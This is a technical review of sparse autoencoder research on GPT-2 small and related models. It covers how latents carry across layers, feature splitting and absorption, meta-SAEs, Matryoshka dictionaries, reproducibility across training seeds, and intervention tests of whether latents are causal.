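Other latents specialise, responding to a narrower range of contexts than related latents in earlier layers. A latent at layer 2 detects "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. Similarly, a latent at layer 5 detects "special" in several contexts, and one at layer 7 focuses on "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. Balcells and colleagues found these cases with software that groups strongly connected latents. They don't say how common combination or specialisation is, and they have no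 theory of how specialisation happens.

To test whether the links are causal, they switched off earlier latents in a sample of pairs and measured the change in the later ones. Pairs with higher similarity showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. The experiment may have missed some real causes because it switched off only one latent at a time. If two earlier latents can each activate a later one, switching off either may change nothing.

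Comparing decoder directions would be a simpler way to match latents, since it needs no text. Balcells and colleagues tried this, but their early results were unpromising. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) show what such a comparison can miss in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. In Pythia-160M, they looked for cases where a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the next MLP's output together predict a latent in the following layer. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations.

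In 88% of the 38,125 strong cases, neither of the two source latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the target. The figure was 54% in a more limited check on Gemma 3 4B. Matching latents by direction is therefore a poor way to find what a new latent was computed from. It may still find latents that pass through unchanged, which Droste and colleagues did not test.

### One dictionary for every layer

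If many latents recur from layer to layer, one dictionary might serve the whole model. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained each top-k dictionary on the residual stream after every block, treating the vector at each layer as a separate example. They also considered concatenating each token's vectors from all layers, but this would give the token a single set of activations for the whole model, which wouldn't show at which layer a latent became active.

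Over a large sample of text, individual latents were active at many layers, but on a single token, a latent was often active at only one. The researchers had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. The heatmaps for GPT-2 small looked much like those for the Pythia models, on which they did most of their work.

Lawson and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads across layers using the variance of the layer number, weighted by how strongly the latent is active at each layer. If a latent fires equally at layers 3 and 4 on one token, and equally at layers 8 and 9 on another, the variance is 0.25 for each token separately and 6.5 for both together. The single-token variance is then 3.8% of the total for that latent. In the models they tested, this share was roughly between 1% and 10%.

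This is compatible with the "panic" chain, which seems to stay active through layer after layer, because Bloom's dictionaries are separate. Each can learn its own direction for "panic", and correlation will match the latents even if the direction has turned between layers. In a shared dictionary, a latent has one direction for the whole model, so it may drop out of the top 32 if the stream's representation of "panic" moves away from that direction.

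Lawson and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia by transforming each layer's vectors to resemble those of the final layer. As expected, latents were then active over a wider range of layers on single tokens. But activity pooled over all tokens became more concentrated in particular layers, so changing directions are probably only part of the explanation.

The shared dictionary doesn't seem to learn many slightly different copies of the same latent for different layers, which would be another way to avoid the problem. In the GPT-2 dictionary, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 0.258. It would be about 0.15 for the same number of random directions and close to 1 for near-copies.

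The GPT-2 dictionary has 49,152 latents, one-sixth as many as Bloom's twelve combined. The table compares it with the averages for Bloom's set.

| | Multi-layer dictionary | Bloom's twelve, average |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in total | 49,152 | 294,912 |
| Active per token and layer | 32 | 42 |
| Variance explained | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| Loss increase | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The shared dictionary captures most of the variance but makes predictions much worse. Its loss increase of 0.76 multiplies the perplexity by 2.1. Part of the gap may come from the stream after the last block, which only the shared dictionary has to cover. Lawson and colleagues consider those vectors different in structure because they represent only the next-token prediction. The two groups also used different text and activation rules.

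### How much do the twelve lists repeat one another?

The matching results allow a rough estimate. Count each chain of matched latents as one entry. Layer 0 then contributes all of its 24,576 latents, and each of the other 11 layers adds only those without a match in the layer before. If that share is a, the number of distinct entries is

24,576 × (1 + 11a)

| Share without an earlier match | Distinct entries | Repeats among the 294,912 latents |
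|---|---|---|
| 50% | 159,744 | 46% |
| 65% | 200,294 | 32% |
| 80% | 240,845 | 18% |

Balcells and colleagues' figures range from just over 50% in the early layers to 80% in the later ones, so about a third of Bloom's latents may be near-duplicates of a latent in the previous layer.

This probably understates the overlap between neighbouring layers. A latent that splits into two counts as two new entries, although the information is the same. Dead latents may also inflate the number of unmatched ones. At layer 2, 20% of the latents are dead. If 50% of all latents there were unmatched, including the dead ones, only 37.5% of the live latents would have no match.

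Over longer distances, the estimate may err in the other direction, because small differences can add up along a chain. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, and in the worst case the angles add. For the "panic" chain, the five links between layers 0 and 5 add up to about 50 degrees, so the correlation between the two ends could be as low as 0.64. The real value could be much higher, but treating a long chain as a single entry requires comparing its ends directly.

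Lawson and colleagues' results point to more overlap between layers than one-to-one matching does. In three Pythia models, they compared one dictionary shared across layers with separate dictionaries of the same width and k for each layer. Excluding the last layer, the shared dictionary performed about as well as the separate ones. A set of latents no larger than one layer's dictionary could therefore represent most of what the separate dictionaries represent together. They didn't train matching single-layer dictionaries for GPT-2, and its larger loss increase is a reason not to assume the same result there.

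### Which trends could come from training?

The rise in unmatched latents to 80% is the trend most likely to be partly an artifact of the dictionaries. Bloom's dictionaries for later layers use more latents per token and reconstruct the stream less accurately. Both differences make an exact one-to-one match less likely, even if GPT-2 carries the same information forward. The unusual training run at layer 10 also complicates the comparison.

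Latents may also differ between dictionaries because each dictionary started from its own random weights. Training two dictionaries on the same layer and matching them with the same 0.95 threshold would measure this effect. If only 40% of the latents matched, an unmatched share of 60% between neighbouring layers would not be evidence of changes in the model. Balcells and colleagues report no such baseline, so their figures are best read as measuring how much the published dictionaries differ.

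Training time could also affect comparisons between early and late layers. Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, but Bloom trained every dictionary on 300 million tokens. His early-layer dictionaries may therefore be further from convergence than the later ones.

The shift from token patterns to wider context is harder to attribute to how the autoencoders were trained, because it appears in OpenAI's comparison, where every dictionary had the same width and k. Token entropy also rises with depth in trained Pythia models but not in random ones, which supports the same conclusion.

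## Do larger dictionaries find the same features?

If GPT-2 small has a fixed list of features, wider dictionaries should find more of them until they have found them all, and extra latents should then find nothing new. Bloom trained eight dictionaries on resid_pre of block 8, each twice as wide as the one before, and published them on Neuronpedia as *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*. They make it possible to check this prediction at that one position.

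According to Bloom's training log, all eight runs used the same settings, including the random seed. The narrowest dictionary took two hours to train on one A6000 card, and the widest took seven. Most of the figures below come from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (ICLR 2025), by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues. The last column gives the approximate increase in loss, calculated from the paper's loss-recovered figures using a loss of 11.28 with the stream zeroed and 3.3 for the intact model.

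| Width | L0 | Average latent fires on one token in | Squared error | Loss recovered | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 22 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 0.68 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 39 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 0.46 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 72 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 140 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 0.28 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 280 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 0.23 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 573 | 1.33 | 97.5% | 0.20 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1,159 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 0.18 |
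| 98,304 | 43.9 | 2,239 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 0.16 |

Making the dictionary 128 times as wide reduces the squared error by 58% and the loss increase by about three-quarters. Every doubling helps, though the reduction in error shrinks from 18% at the first doubling to 6% at the last. From 3,072 latents upwards, the number of latents active per token (L0) stays between 42 and 44, so the improvement over that range doesn't come from using more latents per token.

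*Feature Splitting SAEs* describes Bloom's method as identical to that of his original suite, but its dictionary with 24,576 latents has an L0 of 42.9, while the original dictionary at the same layer and width has an L0 of 65.47. The two dictionaries are different, so latent 1681 in one does not correspond to latent 1681 in the other.

### One latent becomes several

The narrowest dictionary has a single latent for days of the week. The dictionary with 49,152 latents has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on, as well as some that fire on several days. This replacement of one latent by several more specific ones in a wider dictionary is called feature splitting. Bussmann and Leask report in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that the original latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions.

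Splitting can also follow grammar. In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, latent 8326 fires on the word "talk". At the next width, seven latents take its place, including these:

- 37123 fires on "talk" as a noun.
- 23912 fires on "talk" as the first word of a sentence.
- 10563 fires on "talk" in phrases such as "let's talk about".
- 25593 fires on "talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point".
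- 12210 still fires on "talk" in general.

A commenter on the stitching post asked whether such latents are alternatives or components that combine, which could be tested by counting how often they fire together. If the "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents almost never fire together, they are alternatives, and the weekday latent is a broader category that includes both. If they usually fire together, they are more like the red, green and blue values that specify a colour, and none of them means much alone.

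The narrow dictionary could already represent "talk" as a noun by combining its "talk" latent with others, so splitting by itself doesn't show that it lacked anything. Bussmann, Leask and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries to find out whether wider ones contain new information.

### Stitching

Because a reconstruction is a sum over latents, researchers can add a latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow one. The latent keeps the activations it had in the wide dictionary, and its contribution is added to the narrow dictionary's output. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent captures information the narrow dictionary missed; if it rises, the latent duplicates part of the vector that the narrow dictionary already reconstructed.

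Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so the researchers predicted the result from the decoder directions. For each wide latent, they found the highest cosine between its direction and any in the narrow dictionary. They called the latent "novel" if this was below 0.7 and a "reconstruction latent" if it was above. Comparing directions is more reliable here than between layers, because both dictionaries describe the same vectors. Above a cosine of 0.5, the cosine comparison also agreed well with a comparison of when the latents fire.

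Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, but note that it is close to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. A simple case shows why the effect of adding a wide latent should change sign there. Suppose the vector to reconstruct is the wide latent's unit direction d, and the only narrow latent that responds has a unit direction w with cosine c to d. The narrow dictionary's best reconstruction is c·w, with a squared error of 1 − c². Adding d at full strength gives c·w + d, which is off by c·w, a squared error of c². The addition therefore helps only if c² is less than 1 − c², that is, if c is below 1/√2.

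Here are the results of adding each latent from the dictionary with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, one at a time:

| Highest cosine with a narrow latent | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The threshold predicts the direction of the change for 80% of the latents. It is very accurate for the novel latents, but almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lower the error. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow dictionary at once reduces its error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two dictionaries.

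One novel latent, number 903, fires on "make sure". The closest latents in the narrow dictionary relate to suggesting or noting (cosine 0.35), certainty (0.30) and protection (0.30). The narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher when latent 903 is active than when it is inactive, while the wider dictionary's error is 0.29 higher. At the other extreme, latent 1290 in the wider dictionary has a cosine of 0.99 with latent 0 in the narrow one, and both fire on "with".

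"Novel" is too strong a word for what the test shows. By the calculation above, the narrow dictionary can already capture up to about half of the squared length of a novel latent's direction. Suppose a weekday latent split into seven perpendicular directions, one for each day. Each would have a cosine of 1/√7 ≈ 0.38 with the original, so all seven would count as novel even though the narrow dictionary had a latent for weekdays. The day latents probably overlap more than this, but a novel latent can still be a finer version of an old one. The test does show that the narrow dictionary was losing information.

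Reconstruction latents can't just be added, so the researchers swapped them. They linked each latent in the wider dictionary to every latent in the narrower one with a cosine similarity above 0.7, then swapped each connected group together. Most individual swaps slightly raised the error, but almost all lowered L0. The researchers could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, through the widths in between, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest. Over the whole sequence, both adding and swapping improved reconstruction on average.

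Most of the novel latents come from the change in width rather than from differences between training runs. A commenter on the stitching post asked for a comparison between dictionaries of the same width, and Leask and colleagues later provided one. In GPT-2 small, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 in another dictionary of equal width. The other 6% had none, compared with 43% (657 of 1,536) in the test above.

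The stitching experiment also worked with two of Google's dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the threshold was 0.4. One possible reason is that several latents in the smaller dictionary together represent what a single latent, with direction d, represents in the larger one. Three perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 0.41 with d capture half of its squared length, so adding d stops helping even though none of the three is very similar to it.

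Bussmann and Leask also used stitching to build what they called Frankenstein's SAE. They started with the 768 latents of the narrowest dictionary and went through the next six in order of width, adding only latents whose cosine similarity with every latent already collected was below 0.7. This gave them 40,214 of the 97,536 latents in those seven dictionaries, or 41%. After they retrained the decoder, this collection reconstructed the stream better than the dictionary with 98,304 latents. The comparison isn't fair, because these hybrids use many more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, while the ordinary dictionary with 12,288 has about 44.

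### Why a wide dictionary combines features

Some reconstruction latents had high cosine similarity with several latents in the narrow dictionary. These wide latents seem to combine properties that the narrow dictionary represents separately, which is the opposite of splitting.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent three colours and three shapes separately, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit vectors, the separate latents each have an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2λ. The combined latent points halfway between them and needs an activation of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both give the same reconstruction, so training favours the combined latent whenever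 the dictionary has room for it.

The nine latents contain no information that the six didn't, and they no longer show that colour and shape vary independently. With ten colours and ten shapes, the dictionary would need 100 latents to replace 20.

### Meta-SAEs

To test whether real latents are combinations of this sort, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. Each direction was one training example, and they used no text or activations. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from a few of its own 2,304 directions, called meta-latents.

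The meta-SAE uses the BatchTopK rule, with an average of four active meta-latents per decoder direction, so each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents on average (49,152 × 4/2,304). Because 49,152 examples are very few for training an autoencoder, the researchers went through them 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

Latent 11329 in the original dictionary fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE breaks it down as follows:

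| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Famous people | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The six descriptions all fit Einstein, although he is not best known for electricity. The six directions account for only part of the Einstein direction. If they were perpendicular, they would make up about 37% of its squared length, a figure obtained by summing the squared activations. The rest may be specific to Einstein or consist of further parts that the meta-SAE had no room for.

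Other latents break down less neatly. The Android latent, for example, splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The "talk" latents fit the pattern well in a separate meta-SAE trained on all eight dictionaries together. The general latent activates one meta-latent, for talking and speaking, and the noun version activates that one plus others, including one for verbs used as nouns.

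To check more than a few examples, the researchers had GPT-4o mini describe the meta-latents, then gave it the descriptions of those active on one latent. It correctly picked that latent's description from five options for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that meta-latents are related to the latents they make up, but the test is fairly easy because the four wrong options came from random latents. The descriptions "science, famous people, German" would be enough to pick out Einstein from four unrelated topics, but Edison or Newton would be much harder to rule out.

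The meta-latents also resemble ordinary latents in narrower dictionaries, especially the one with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. As the stitching results also indicated, latents in wider dictionaries are largely combinations of latents in narrower ones.

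### Does the meta-SAE create the parts it finds?

A meta-SAE has to describe every direction with a few parts, whether or not GPT-2 uses those parts. One reader objected that even an ideal dictionary might allow a small meta-SAE with some reconstruction error, since the meta-SAE could save space by handling rare latents badly. Someone replied that the latents of an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing.

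A rough calculation supports the reply up to a point. If we compared a random direction in 768 dimensions with 2,304 other random directions, the four closest would together capture only about 5% of its squared length. Training would raise this, but not to anywhere near 55%. The decoder directions of the wide dictionary therefore share structure that the meta-SAE didn't create.

The meta-SAE's settings affect how it divides latents. The setting of four determines the number of parts per latent, and the number of meta-latents, 2,304, determines the level of detail. A meta-SAE as wide as the original dictionary could copy it, leaving every latent undivided. The narrow dictionary, with 3,072 latents, offers another way to relate latents. The researchers linked latents that share a meta-latent, then separately linked latents that are similar to the same latent in the narrow dictionary. With equal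 numbers of links, the two methods had only about 29% in common. Both give sensible parts for the Einstein latent, but they differ on which other latents it is related to.

The experiment therefore shows that many latents from larger dictionaries can be divided, but not that the meta-latents are the correct parts. For some purposes, "Einstein" may be a better unit than "German", even if the "Einstein" direction contains a German component.

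### What the two tests rule out

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (none of its members can be divided). They conclude that no single dictionary width gives a canonical set. They found through stitching that narrower dictionaries miss information that wider ones contain, which counts against completeness. Their meta-SAE results count against atomicity, because latents in a wide dictionary are often combinations. Since each width gives a different set of latents, they say that the choice of width is subjective.

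The study covers only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of latents. The dictionary with 98,304 latents is probably incomplete, since it still has some error, but no wider dictionary was available to show what it misses. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist. They argue that larger SAEs are unlikely to find them and that anyone who wants them should look for other methods.

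For practical work, they recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. Their probing tests on GPT-2 small support this. They trained classifiers on the single best latent for each of eight datasets, and the relationship between width and accuracy was complicated and varied across datasets.

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. Someone who wants to detect text about Einstein needs one latent that fires reliably, even if it could be divided further. Having several levels can even be an advantage. In a small experiment on three cities, switching from the "Tokyo" latent to the "Paris" latent changed the country, language, continent and currency that GPT-2 associated with Tokyo all at once. Changing only some meta-latents could make GPT-2 associate Tokyo with French and the euro while still placing it in Japan, though some of the margins were small.

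This defence works for uses that depend on latents someone has found, but not for claims about a whole list of latents. Bloom chose the number of latents at layer 8, so we can't infer from it how many features GPT-2 has there. We also can't conclude from a missing latent that the model lacks the feature. For example, a search for "make sure" in the narrowest dictionary would find nothing, even though the information was in the residual stream.

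### The same width, trained again

Some kinds of dictionaries are less interchangeable at the same width than the 94% overlap suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of top-k dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one between the two dictionaries in each pair to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions gave the same match, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

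Only 42% of latents were shared between dictionaries with 32,768 latents trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, though an earlier write-up by EleutherAI gave 53%. The figure was 30% for a dictionary with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many, but not all, of the unshared latents were hard to explain. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its explanation scored 0.85 on a detection test. The closest latent in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.44 and seemed to respond to punctuation, though that explanation scored only 0.49. Someone who trained only the second dictionary could have missed the easily understood legal-citation latent.

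The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or raised k, and rose when they trained for longer. On GPT-2, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, including the standard ReLU type, overlapped more than top-k ones. Bloom's dictionaries are therefore probably more reproducible than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's wider set is probably the least reproducible of the main releases. These are inferences, since Paulo and Belrose didn't retrain the released dictionaries.

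Changing the training text as well as the starting weights is a harder test. In the Apollo Research experiments on GPT-2 small, the random seed controlled both, and Braun and colleagues found that their results at layers 2, 6 and 10 were robust across two seeds. But dictionaries with similar scores can have different latents, as their plain end-to-end dictionaries showed. Neither study changes the training text alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the variation comes from the data.

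Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in an independently trained dictionary. Across several models, layers and widths, the stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

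Groups of unstable latents reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear, so the unstable latents weren't simply noise. For example, one training run might produce three latents in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and a second run might produce three latents in the same plane, rotated by 60 degrees. The nearest directions would then have a cosine of 0.5, below the 0.7 threshold, so none of the latents would count as shared even though both sets span the same plane. A count of shared latents can therefore understate how much two dictionaries have in common.

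### Feature absorption

Splitting produces narrower latents that are still easy to understand. Absorption is worse because the general latent seems to keep its meaning but has exceptions that can't be predicted from its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found absorption while studying how dictionaries represent the first letter of a word, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, and described it in *A is for Absorption*.

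In a Google dictionary for layer 3 of that model, latent 6510 seems to fire on words starting with S. It classifies them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which is specific to that word, fires instead. Its direction also contains a small "starts with S" component.

The researchers found the "starts with S" direction by training a linear probe for the first letter on the residual stream. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510, the general latent. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on words that activate it, so the two contribute about the same amount of the direction.

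Two interventions showed that Gemma uses this contribution. Switching off latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to give the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before switching it off. The model still represents the fact that "short" starts with S, but the latent that appears to stand for this fact doesn't activate on the word.

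The cause is the same pressure that produces the "blue square" latent. In a toy example, Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made one feature (the child) occur only when another (the parent) was present. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned the sum of the two directions. With both features at strength 1, this reduces the L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, as before, with no reconstruction error and no extra latent.

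"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model dictionary it tested, hundreds in all, including some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing the width or sparsity could reduce absorption but not remove it. A dashboard won't reveal it, because the top examples show only where a latent fires. To find the gaps, a user has to start from words that should activate the latent and look for those that don't.

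Their main study didn't include GPT-2 small, but the Einstein latent may have absorbed a first-letter feature. One of its six parts is "words starting with a capital E", and the meta-SAE also finds a part for words starting with R in a latent for rugby. Absorption would produce parts like these. A direct test would be to find a latent for capital E in the same dictionary and check whether it fails to activate on "Einstein".

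EleutherAI suggested in its first write-up that absorption might also explain some of the differences between seeds, since two dictionaries could absorb the same general feature into different specific latents and have a similar loss. In the later paper, Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their dictionaries, but they warn that the existing test was designed mostly for the residual stream and may not suit MLP outputs.

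### Matryoshka dictionaries

One proposed remedy builds several widths into a single dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and chooses a series of increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the vector by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds up the errors:

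loss = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂(mᵢ)‖² + sparsity term

Here x̂(mᵢ) is the reconstruction from only the first mᵢ latents. The early latents have to be general because they must reconstruct x without the later ones.

The toy example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the word "short", the vector is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one. If the "starts with S" latent fires, the first group reconstructs one of them and has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. The full dictionary can reconstruct the vector perfectly either way, so these are also the total errors. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.7. In the first section's two-dimensional example, λ was 0.12.

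In a similar toy model with a tree of parent and child features, an ordinary dictionary showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true features. The method was also tried on a four-layer model trained on simple stories and on Gemma 2 2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the Gemma results from SAEBench, where Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption, splitting and combination than other types. They were also among the best at finding and removing particular concepts, and got better or stayed level as they grew wider. Their reconstruction is slightly worse, according to *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies the method to a recommender system.

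The same 2025 summary states that Matryoshka training doesn't fully solve these problems, and proposes further steps to reduce redundancy and make the latents more stable. Whoever trains the autoencoder must also choose the group sizes, which determine which features count as general. A feature that just misses the first group can still be absorbed by a more specific latent in its own group, because no smaller reconstruction depends on it.

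Neither Bloom's suite nor OpenAI's uses this method. The layer 8 width series is a partial substitute. If a latent in a wide dictionary fails to fire where it should, a user can check whether a broader latent in a narrower dictionary fires there.

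## Do the latents correspond to variables the model uses?

For GPT-2 small to use latent 1681, the Star Wars latent in Bloom's layer 5 dictionary, to complete the name "Obi-Wan", three separate things must be true. First, the latent must correlate with the topic, which anyone can check on its dashboard. Second, changing its activation must change the output as predicted, so switching it off should make "Kenobi" less likely. Third, in GPT-2's own computation, earlier blocks must write along the latent's direction when they detect the series, and later blocks must read that direction to produce the name.

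If no later block uses the information that a latent tracks, the latent will correlate with the topic but have no effect on the output. But a hard enough push along almost any direction will change the output, even if GPT-2 never uses that direction on ordinary text.

### Why correlation doesn't predict effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics computed from activations and outputs on natural text generally can't determine what an intervention will do. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every natural prompt, and the output on those prompts is twice their shared value. The model might double the first coordinate, double the second, or add the two, and the data fit all three possibilities equally well. But adding 1 to the first coordinate alone would raise the output by 2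 in the first case, 0 in the second, and 1 in the third.

Anyone with the model's weights can use gradients to estimate a latent's effect on the output, because a backward pass gives the slope of the output along the latent's direction. Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of language model and dictionary, drawn from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They switched off single latents and checked whether gradients and linear probes on the latents' activations had predicted the sign of the change in output. When switching off a latent had any effect, gradients were right 91% to 97% of the time and probes 17% to 35%. The probes may have done worse than chance because they read only the last token. If a latent fires only on earlier tokens, its probe predicts no change.

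In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that a correlational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the one ranked 23rd raised that probability from 34.9% to 40.3%. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Their groups of comparable prompts had at most 11 prompts each. Larger groups would cover more directions, which might shrink the gap between probes and gradients.

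### Removing and clamping latents

OpenAI's ablation test directly measures how removing a latent affects the model's output. Gao and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2's computations are sparse, its natural units should fire rarely and have narrow effects. At layer 8, removing one latent changes the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the logits over 16 positions, compared with about 60% for one coordinate of the residual stream.

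These effects are narrow only by comparison. If spread evenly over the 16 positions, they would cover 5,000 to 7,000 vocabulary tokens at each position. One position accounts for 6.25% of the logits, so an average of 10% means that the effects typically extend beyond a single prediction.

Raising k made the effects narrower until the dictionaries became dense. Token patterns explain latents best at small k, so the dictionaries with the narrowest effects weren't the easiest to describe.

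Even a very narrow effect could be one that nobody would have predicted. Gao and colleagues report that removing a latent typically had effects they could predict from when it fires, and give examples from GPT-2:

- One latent fires inside quotation marks, especially nested ones. It promotes closing marks, including tokens that close several sets at once.
- Another fires when an unexpected token interrupts a repeated pattern. It promotes more interruptions later, but immediately after the interruption it promotes the token that would resume the pattern.

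They call these observations subjective, and they didn't count how often their predictions were right.

They also tried clamping, which holds a latent at a chosen value while the model generates text. To find a latent for profanity, they wrote a prompt and chose some next tokens as positive examples and others as negative. They computed the gradient of the difference between the two groups' logits with respect to each latent, multiplied it by the latent's activation, and inspected the latents with the highest products. They report, without giving figures, that GPT-2 produced significantly less profanity when they clamped the profanity latent to negative values, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

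The clamp sets the latent's activation to a negative value, which never happens in normal use, so it pushes the stream away from the latent's direction even where the latent wasn't active. This makes the direction a useful control, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 normally relies on the direction when it swears. The copied words suggest that GPT-2 has at least one other way to produce swear words, because a model can repeat a token without representing that it is rude.

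A gentler intervention subtracts only what the chosen latents contribute:

x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen latents, zᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The parts of the stream that the dictionary fails to reconstruct stay in place, so a bad reconstruction can't be mistaken for an effect of the latents. The experiments in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) apply this to the OpenAI dictionaries with 32,000 or so latents at all 12 layers. The paper also gives their k as 32, which confirms the likely value.

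### Separating a city's country from its continent

Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether the public dictionaries have separate latents for two facts that GPT-2 knows about a city. They took the task from RAVEL, a benchmark for separating related facts, and used the same 40 cities as in their reconstruction test, all with single-token names. Each prompt began with five solved examples, because GPT-2 small answers poorly without them. For a pair of cities such as Paris and Tokyo, the test works as follows:

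1. Run GPT-2 on a prompt about each city and record the latents at the city's name.
2. Copy a chosen set of latents from the Tokyo run into the Paris run.
3. Decode the result and let GPT-2 complete "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is a city in the continent of".

If the set represents only the country, the answers should be Japan and Europe. If it represents only the continent, they should be France and Asia. The score is the average of the accuracies on the two prompts.

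The researchers didn't choose the latents by reading labels. They trained a mask to choose them, with one number m for each latent:

f = (1 − σ(m/T)) f_Paris + σ(m/T) f_Tokyo

Here σ is the logistic function, and training lowers T from 10 to 0.1. For a latent with m = 1, Tokyo's share rises from 52% to above 99.99%, so each latent is eventually either copied or left alone. The researchers trained the mask on 70% of the 1,600 city pairs for each fact and kept 20% for the final test.

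They compared four dictionaries with two other ways of dividing the stream. The baseline was the stream's own 768 coordinates, which they call neurons. The upper reference was distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns a rotation of the stream together with the mask. The table gives results after blocks 1 and 5 for attempts to change only the country.

| Units copied | Country changed, block 1 | Continent kept, block 1 | Score, block 1 | Score, block 5 |
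|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94 | 94 |
| OpenAI latents | 95% | 51% | 73 | 70 |
| Stream coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71 | 73 |
| Apollo latents, with downstream reconstruction | 86% | 33% | 59 | 44 |
| Apollo latents, end-to-end | 84% | 24% | 54 | 44 |
| Bloom latents | 49% | 36% | 43 | 64 |

The pattern was similar when the aim was to change only the continent. DAS scored 96 after both blocks, while OpenAI's dictionaries scored 73 and 70, and Bloom's scored 45 and 62.

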